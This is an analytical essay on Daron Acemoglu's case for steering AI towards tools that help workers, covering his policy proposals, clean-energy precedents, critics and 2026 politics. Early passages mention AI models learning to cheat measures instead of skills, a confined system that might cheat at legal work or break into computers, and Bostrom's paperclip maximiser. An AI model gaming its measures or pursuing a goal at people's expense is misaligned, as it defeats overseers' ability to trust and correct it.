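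The next step in Acemoglu's argument is more speculative. When developers train a general model to be better at legal work, they adjust the same weights that it uses for everything else. He suspects that this leads to a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of a measure instead of the skill that the measure is meant to test, and that each new round of training may distort the model's behaviour on other tasks. He compares the result to "a brittle house of cards", but admits that the models are too complex and opaque for anyone to know whether he is right.

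He wants developers to use simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and to confine models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. He thinks the most practical way to do this is to build applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. He compares today's leading models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, which nobody should rely on until they are roadworthy.

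Gans replies that Acemoglu offers a false choice, because such systems can be "super AND distorted". He points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that sacrifices everything else to its goal of making paperclips. Intelligence makes the machine better at pursuing this goal but doesn't correct it. Wiener had much the same worry in 1960, when he imagined a program filling a warehouse with bottles.

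Acemoglu's answer depends partly on how he defines intelligence. In the exchange with Gans, he points out that plants and insects also pursue goals on their own, and says that real intelligence is general and well adapted to its surroundings. By that definition, a machine that destroyed the world to make paperclips wouldn't be intelligent, but it would be just as dangerous to people.

If he is right about overfitting, models should tend to become less reliable overall as developers add skills. Researchers could test this by training a model for one task and measuring how it does on unrelated ones. So far the leading models have improved at mathematics, software and research at the same time, which isn't what one would expect if he were right. The first half of his argument, that poor measures teach bad behaviour, is much stronger, and it also applies to superintelligent systems.

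Confinement could still be sensible even if his diagnosis is wrong. A system that can only read and write legal documents might cheat at legal work, but it would have less opportunity to break into other people's computers. Gans objects that nobody would have discovered most of AI's present uses under such restrictions, and that people can deal with many of the problems after they appear, as they do with each other's faults. He admits to a bias, because he has a start-up that strict rules might have prevented. His argument works for mistakes people can undo, but it is less convincing for systems whose mistakes might be permanent.

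### If the forecast is right

Even if the AI laboratories are right that machines can soon surpass people at nearly everything, that wouldn't show that AGI is worth building. Similarly, a biologist who correctly predicts that human cloning will become possible hasn't given anyone a reason to do it. Acemoglu can therefore dispute the promised cures and abundance without disputing the predictions of when AGI will be possible.

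Forecasters of AGI, unlike weather forecasters, can affect whether their forecast comes true. Companies that spend enormous sums on AGI because they expect it are helping to bring it about. If they spent the money on something else, AGI might arrive much later. So its likely arrival can't by itself justify the spending, although a company may still fear that a rival will build it first.

However, if the forecast is accurate, Acemoglu's alternative is weaker. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, tools for workers would no longer protect most jobs, and the labour share in the task model would fall towards zero. People could still be well off if they owned some of the machines or received part of the profits, but those who owned no machines would be in Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, unable to bargain by refusing to work.

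Acemoglu thinks democracy might not survive this. He asked Lichtenberg in June what it would do to social peace if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs, and said, "Wherever that has happened in the past, you've had revolutions." That is too strong, because youth unemployment passed 50% in Greece and Spain after the 2008 financial crisis and neither country had a revolution, though many voters deserted the established parties. Acemoglu added that revolutions are unpredictable and that he had no idea how social media might change things. But young Greeks and Spaniards could hope for a recovery or look for work abroad, and neither would help much if AGI had taken their jobs.

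He also thinks AGI would arrive at a bad time. Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail'*, reports that Acemoglu sees Donald Trump as a symptom of an infection that had been weakening American democracy for years. Governments would have to share out the gains from AGI while many voters already distrusted them.

By October Acemoglu sounded more alarmed about the timing as well. Life.ru's *Работы не будет* (2026), a Russian report on his interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel, reports his warning that the labour market as we know it could disappear within ten years and that the race for superintelligence threatens democratic institutions. This is hard to reconcile with his July estimate that AI would replace less than 5% of work in the same period. The second-hand report may have omitted a condition, such as "if the laboratories succeed". The two statements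 would then be compatible, because the October warning would describe what happens if the laboratories reach their goal. He doubts that they will reach it soon, and thinks that ordinary workers would have little reason to celebrate if they did.

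## How AI's direction could be changed

Acemoglu's fifth premise is that policy and public pressure can change what developers build, so workers and voters needn't wait to find out whether the laboratories succeed. *Power and Progress* sets out a three-part strategy, which The Irish Times (2023) describes as "altering the narrative", building countervailing powers, and finding technical and legal remedies for particular problems. Countervailing powers are organised groups, such as unions, civil society and voters, that can check the people who control a technology.

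Acemoglu and Johnson take this approach from the American Progressives of the early twentieth century. Journalists such as Ida Tarbell, who investigated Standard Oil, turned the public against monopolies. Reformers organised, and Congress passed laws on competition and food safety.

### Why the story comes first

Acemoglu and Johnson write, in a passage of the book that MIT Sloan reprints, that redirecting technology "can start only by altering the narrative and the norms". This follows from their theory of persuasion. Officials who admire technology leaders will ask them what to do, much as officials in 2008 listened to the bankers. People who think a technology can develop in only one way also have no reason to organise and demand a different path. For the same reason, *Rebalancing AI* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023) attacks the attitude of "just let AI happen".

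When the book came out, Johnson told an interviewer that their proposals were meant to show "how easy it would be to change that vision". By February 2026 he, Acemoglu and Autor had little to say about how to change the ideology of a scientific field. The two positions are compatible if they concern different people. Voters and officials can change their minds about what AI is for even if computer scientists still want AGI. Governments could then pay for other kinds of AI, and some researchers would take the funding whatever they believed. In the February paper, the three therefore try to get around the ideology instead of refuting it.

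Change has to start with the story only if the laws can't pass until the story changes, and in that case the February paper is wrong to start with the laws. Public opinion suggests that part of the story is already changing, with little influence from economists. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 52% of American workers were worried about AI's effect on their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42% thought it would reduce their opportunities, compared with 30% of those who didn't use it. But worried workers may want a ban or a retraining course rather than a different kind of AI.

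Reason objects that technology companies already face plenty of countervailing power, including a hostile press and many pressure groups. But this power affects the companies' reputations more than their decisions, since a critical article doesn't give anyone a say in what a company trains next.

### Clean energy

Acemoglu has a much better precedent than the Progressives for changing a technology's direction. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and two colleagues, models an economy that can use clean or dirty energy. Scientists in the model work on whichever pays better, and dirty energy technology starts out more advanced.

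An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose dirty energy has a productivity of 100 and clean energy 50, and that whichever one scientists work on improves by 10% a year. The more productive technology has the bigger market, so all the scientists choose dirty energy and the gap keeps growing. If the government pays them to switch, clean energy catches up in a little over seven years. The government can then stop paying, because clean energy has become the more profitable field. If it waits ten years to start, it will have to pay them for about seventeen years.

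In the model, it is therefore better to act early, and the help can be temporary if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. Its optimal policy includes both a carbon tax and research subsidies, because a tax alone would have to be very high to redirect research.

Solar power has followed a similar course. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, other governments also subsidised it, and Chinese factories expanded to meet demand. In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak and colleagues found that the cost of solar modules fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012, and attributed roughly 60% of the fall to policies that enlarged the market. Without those policies, solar power might have stayed a specialist product for satellites and remote buildings.

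Progress in clean energy can also be reversed. Acemoglu and colleagues later found that clean energy patents declined relative to fossil fuel patents after the American shale gas boom made gas cheap.

AI is harder to steer than energy for two reasons. First, a government can measure the carbon in a tonne of coal and tax it, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much a language model automates. Second, progress on AI that helps workers overlaps with progress on AI that replaces them. A better solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant, but a model that gets better at advising electricians may also get better at replacing them. If so, tools for workers can't gain the kind of lead that would let a government stop subsidizing them.

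### The nine policy directions

The February paper doesn't match its policies to causes one by one, but most of them have a target.

| Problem | Policy directions in the February paper | From Acemoglu's other work |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want cheap automation | Public purchasing in health care and education; AI expertise in government | |
| Research follows the dominant companies | Grants; competitive prizes | |
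| Taxes and business models favour the wrong products | More equal taxes on labour and software | Digital advertising tax |
| A few companies dominate | Antitrust enforcement | Markets for data |
| Employers gain by making workers replaceable | Worker voice; protection of workers' expertise | |
| Professions keep newcomers out | Looser licensing | |

### Governments as customers

The simplest way for a government to get more pro-worker AI is to buy it. In 2023 the United States spent about 18% of GDP on health care and 6% on education. Public insurance paid for 43% of health spending, or $2.1 trillion, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues want federal officials to set goals, buy tools that meet them, and perhaps have public insurance pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. They don't want officials to develop AI or dictate exactly how teachers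 and nurses use it. They also propose a federal advisory division to help other agencies, because governments would need many more people who understand AI.

Public money can spread a technology quickly, as it did with electronic health records. About 10% of American hospitals had them before a 2009 law offered payments to hospitals that adopted them and penalized those that didn't. Within a decade nearly all hospitals had them. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found in 2017 that the law caused much of this increase. Among hospitals that qualified for the payments, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the law and 14.2 after it. Among those that didn't qualify, it rose by 0.1 points a year before the law and only 3.3 after it.

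It is much less clear that doctors benefited. In a 2016 study, Christine Sinsky and colleagues watched 57 American doctors at work and found that they spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. The study has no comparison from before the law, and doctors complained about paperwork then too. But many practices later hired scribes to type while the doctor talked, which created new tasks for people, though not the kind Acemoglu has in mind.

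The law paid hospitals to install and use the records, and they did. A law that paid hospitals to adopt AI might spread it just as widely, even if nurses hated the software. To avoid this, officials would have to pay for results such as more time with patients, which are harder to measure than installation. Officials may also prefer to save money. A state with a budget deficit has the same reason as any company to buy a tool that lets it employ fewer teachers.

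### Grants and prizes

Public money can also pay for research that companies neglect. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "surely enough money to move the needle". They particularly want research on how to design AI that improves people's decisions and helps them learn. Human-AI teams have had mixed results, which shows that designers need this research.

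Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, so $3 billion in public grants could not support a rival to the leading general models. But the grants could pay for many experiments with nurses and mechanics, because those don't require training a new model from scratch.

The paper suggests awarding some of the money through prizes, so that officials don't have to choose the winners in advance. Its model is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the successor to the agency that funded Licklider's work. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross the Mojave Desert, but the best entry covered only about seven miles of the 142-mile course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. Google later hired the leader of the winning team to start its self-driving car project.

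This is a good example of a government steering a technology towards automation. A prize for pro-worker AI would need an equally clear criterion for winning. "Makes mechanics' skills more valuable" is not clear enough, because judges might have to follow mechanics' pay and responsibilities for years to tell whether an entry had met it.

China lets many subsidised companies compete and expects most of them to fail, but the paper itself acknowledges that American voters may not tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

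### Taxes on software and advertising

The February paper proposes making the tax on hiring and training people equal to the tax on equipment and software. One advantage is that no official would have to decide whether a program is pro-worker. In the 2020 paper on the tax code, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that moving to the best tax rates in their model would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. The second figure is small, and both depend on employers responding to taxes as the model assumes. There is little direct evidence that they do.

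A higher tax on equipment would also fall on tools that help workers, such as an electrician's cable stripper. Cutting the tax on labour avoids this, but the government has to replace the lost revenue.

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) propose a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year, in the same spirit as taxes on cigarettes. They hope this would make room for services that earn money in other ways, such as subscriptions.

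They cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues on why people use products they wish didn't exist. Students in that study wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month if everyone else stayed on it. But many would have paid to have everyone, including themselves, leave together, and the average offer was about $28. These students would look like satisfied users in ordinary market figures.

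The digital advertising tax is better suited to discouraging manipulation than automation. Companies sell most AI for work through subscriptions and usage fees, so the tax would barely affect sales of a program that replaces accountants. It might even encourage Google and Meta to sell more automation to businesses, since the tax wouldn't apply to that income.

### Competition and markets for data

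Stricter merger rules could stop dominant companies from buying every promising start-up, and rules against predatory pricing could stop them from driving out the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues hope this would leave space for business models that suit workers better.

American antitrust history offers some support. In 1956 the telephone monopoly Bell settled an antitrust case by letting other companies use all its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telephone equipment, where Bell still kept competitors out. Antitrust action can therefore change who innovates, but a dozen new AI companies might still all sell automation because their customers ask for it.

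Better data markets could give electricians a reason to write the repair records that developers lack. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson support paying people for their data and having them bargain through data unions, an idea the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has long promoted.

They want unions because people bargain badly alone. Acemoglu and three colleagues explained why in *Too Much Data* (2022). If two friends have similar habits, a company that has bought one friend's data can predict much of what the other would do. The second friend's data is then worth little to the company, so they sell it cheaply even if they care about privacy, whereas a union could refuse to sell on behalf of both friends.

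However, paying for data doesn't determine how the buyer uses it. An electricians' data union might get its best offer from a company that plans to build a robot electrician. Its members could at least turn the offer down if enough of them stuck together.

### Unions, works councils and workers' expertise

Two of the policy directions, worker voice and legal protection for expertise, would give workers more control. Worker voice means a formal part in decisions about AI. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that few employees would willingly train an apprentice whose job was to replace them, yet companies now train AI on their employees' work. In Brynjolfsson's study of customer service staff, for example, the AI assistant had learned from the company's agents. It helped new agents most, while the best agents, whose methods it had learned, gained little.

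A right to refuse would change this only if employers couldn't make consent a condition of the job. Employers usually own what their staff produce at work, so the law would have to change substantially. Stronger rights for authors and artists, which the paper also favours, might help the biggest AI companies, since they can best afford to pay.

The best evidence on worker voice comes from Germany, and most of it is encouraging. Sebastian Findeisen, Wolfgang Dauth and Oliver Schlenker found in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that works councils didn't stop plants from adopting robots. They did influence which robots the plants bought, and existing workers got more training and were less likely to leave. Other research by Dauth and colleagues found that most of the harm from robots in Germany fell on young people, because factories created fewer jobs for them. Works councils are made up of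 current employees, so they don't include the young people who would have been hired.

Germany stopped requiring certain companies founded after August 1994 to give workers seats on their boards, but kept the requirement for older ones. This let Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compare the two groups. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), they found that companies with workers on the board invested more and outsourced less, but did not pay more. Capital's share of income rose, so labour's fell. This eases the fear that workers will block investment, but doesn't support the hope that workers on boards will raise the labour share.

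Strong unions can also simply oppose a technology. When dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts went on strike in October 2024, they demanded a ban on automating the ports, unlike the West Coast union that Acemoglu admires.

Critics on the left think Acemoglu says too little about how workers would gain this power. In 2026 Jacobin welcomed his concern for workers but called his proposals "all too vague". In *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), a Jacobin review of Acemoglu's new book, Gerard Di Trolio argues that Acemoglu needs a fuller account of class, war and worker organisation. Di Trolio accepts that institutions matter and asks how people make them and whose power they entrench.

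The criticism is fair, because the February paper has only one paragraph on worker voice. It suggests that unions should speak up for workers' needs and that governments should update safety rules to limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Acemoglu said in MIT Economics' *Retooling to help democracy revive* that supporters of democracy "really need to have the working classes in your coalition". That explains why he wants organised workers but not how they would organise. Without them, the strategy lacks its second part.

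The ninth policy direction, looser licensing, would take power away from some workers. Doctors' organisations have long resisted letting nurse practitioners do more, and better AI tools could make those limits worse for patients. But the limits may sometimes protect patients too. David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that in emergency departments for American veterans, nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer than doctors did, and their patients had 20% more preventable hospital stays in the following month. Perhaps AI could close that gap, and a hospital could test this before anyone changed the law.

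### Steering or redistribution?

All these policies try to change what developers build. Governments could instead leave that choice to the market and redistribute the proceeds. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz compare the two approaches in *Steering Technological Progress* and find that steering technology is most valuable when redistribution works badly.

Suppose one technology would give owners 15 and cost workers 5, while another would give each group 3. The first creates more in total, 10 against 6. To leave workers as well off as the second would, the government has to move 8 from owners to workers. If it can do this without losing any money, owners keep 7 and there is no reason to prefer the second technology. But if half the money is lost to tax avoidance or discouraged investment, owners have to give up 16, which leaves them with a loss of 1. The second technology is then better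 for owners and no worse for workers.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that as machines make labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink, and beyond some point a government should concentrate on redistribution. If machines can do nearly everything, it makes little sense to hold them back so that people can earn a small wage. The case for Acemoglu's policies is therefore strongest if AI keeps improving but stops short of AGI, or takes a long time to reach it.

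### The case against steering

In July 2026, Korinek, Brynjolfsson and two other researchers organised a short statement on AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and calls for institutions to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Acemoglu and Stiglitz signed it, according to The Decoder. More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by the first day, and nearly 2,000 had signed two days later.

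The signatories included Tyler Cowen, who disputes much of Acemoglu's account of automation, and Reid Hoffman, whom *Power and Progress* quotes as one of AI's true believers. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. They were probably all able to sign because the statement names no policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) says the organisers got broad agreement by keeping it "tight and vague". A less likely explanation is that the story is changing even among the people Acemoglu blames. Acemoglu probably read more into the statement than many of the others did. He wrote that the focus on AGI was "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and that he was happy so many thought leaders had agreed on steering.

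The economist John Cochrane replied, "You must be kidding." He objected that policymakers would act before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed steering for destroying nuclear power and for holding back technology in Europe.

His history is one-sided. Parliament extended James Watt's steam engine patent until 1800, which helped Watt block rival designs, and governments built the first nuclear reactors before regulators made later ones so expensive. These facts undermine the idea that technology develops well when governments leave it alone, but they also support his doubts about officials' judgement.

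Governments sometimes back companies that fail. The US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent Tesla $465 million, which the company repaid early. An investor might be satisfied with that record, but a politician hears far more about Solyndra. Acemoglu's tax and antitrust proposals largely avoid this problem because they don't require officials to pick products, but his proposals for purchasing and grants still face it.

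Noah Smith makes a narrower objection in *Book review*, his Noahpinion post on *Power and Progress*. He calls the book's central claim, that society can push entrepreneurs to augment people instead of replacing them, "not well-supported". Clean energy shows that governments can redirect innovation, but Smith is right that no government has yet deliberately moved a whole technology from replacing workers to helping them.

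Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, favours "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try things without asking first. He credits this approach with America's lead in internet companies and worries that heavy regulation of AI would help China overtake America.

This is a good argument against rules that delay everything, but it applies less well to paying for tools that make nurses or engineers more productive. China also steers technology extensively, so Thierer's own example is weak evidence against steering in general. A different worry is that if one country pays to develop pro-worker AI, others may profit from it, as happened with solar power. Germany paid much of the early cost, and the world got cheap solar panels, but several of Germany's largest panel makers went bankrupt while Chinese companies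 took over the market.

### Voters or experts?

People who want to steer AI disagree about who should do it. Acemoglu's October 2026 exchange with Gans covers four arguments for leaving the direction to experts: that polarised democracies make bad decisions, that AI is too complicated for most citizens, that competition between laboratories and countries keeps developers in line, and that today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust. Acemoglu finds much of this unconvincing. He thinks societies can overcome polarisation and that big decisions sometimes bring people together.

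Ireland offers some support for this. Before its 2018 referendum on abortion, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people spent months hearing evidence and recommended changing the law. About two thirds of voters then agreed. One success doesn't show that the same would work for AI, where the facts can change during the discussion.

The argument from complexity is flawed because people can choose a goal without knowing the methods for reaching it. Most people couldn't set interest rates, but they can decide that they want low inflation and have a central bank pursue it. But AI has no goal as simple as an inflation target, and a law requiring developers to "complement people" would leave experts to decide almost everything. The argument about competition is also weak, because rivals can compete hard while all developing AI in the same direction.

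Gans has some sympathy with the demand for a democratic voice. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and which the company wrote without a public convention. But he also thinks Acemoglu's plan to confine AI to safe domains resembles the top-down engineering that Acemoglu criticises in his latest book, since a majority can restrict experiments as easily as an expert can.

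In *Democratic control of the means of prediction* (2022), a response to an earlier talk by Acemoglu, the economist Maximilian Kasy makes the demand for democracy more precise. He describes AI as a system that uses data to get the highest possible score on some measure. He asks who chooses the measure, who owns the data and who runs the system, and wants democratic control over each. A hospital, for instance, could let patients and nurses help choose the goal of its scheduling software without asking them to understand the code.

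### What politicians want

If voters did decide, they might not choose what Acemoglu wants. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used language models to find the speeches about AI and work and to classify the responses that politicians proposed. Of these responses, 55.2% encouraged AI through investment and support, 21.8% involved regulation and restriction, 20.6% involved training, and 2.3% involved compensation for workers who lose out.

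The radical left most clearly supported restricting AI. Greens were evenly split, and social democrats leaned towards adoption despite seeing about as much threat as opportunity. The radical right, like the mainstream right, favoured adoption, even though earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Parties in government were keener on AI than parties in opposition.

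These categories don't quite fit Acemoglu's programme, because a grant for pro-worker AI would count as encouragement and a tax on robots as restriction, and he might want both. So the figures don't measure how many politicians want to change AI's direction. They show that few are discussing the compensation workers would need if attempts to change it failed. AI and work is also still a minor subject, and came up in less than 1% of speeches even in 2026.

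Some politicians in the United States want to slow AI down instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to suspend construction of new AI data centres. A suspension would affect the speed of AI more than its direction, because a company with fewer data centres could still use them all for automation.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the publication Transformer judged that AI probably decided few votes but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

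Only the concern about jobs is close to Acemoglu's, and it could just as easily lead to unemployment benefits as to pro-worker AI. Any law would also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. To tax labour and software equally, Congress would probably have to undo part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in 2025.
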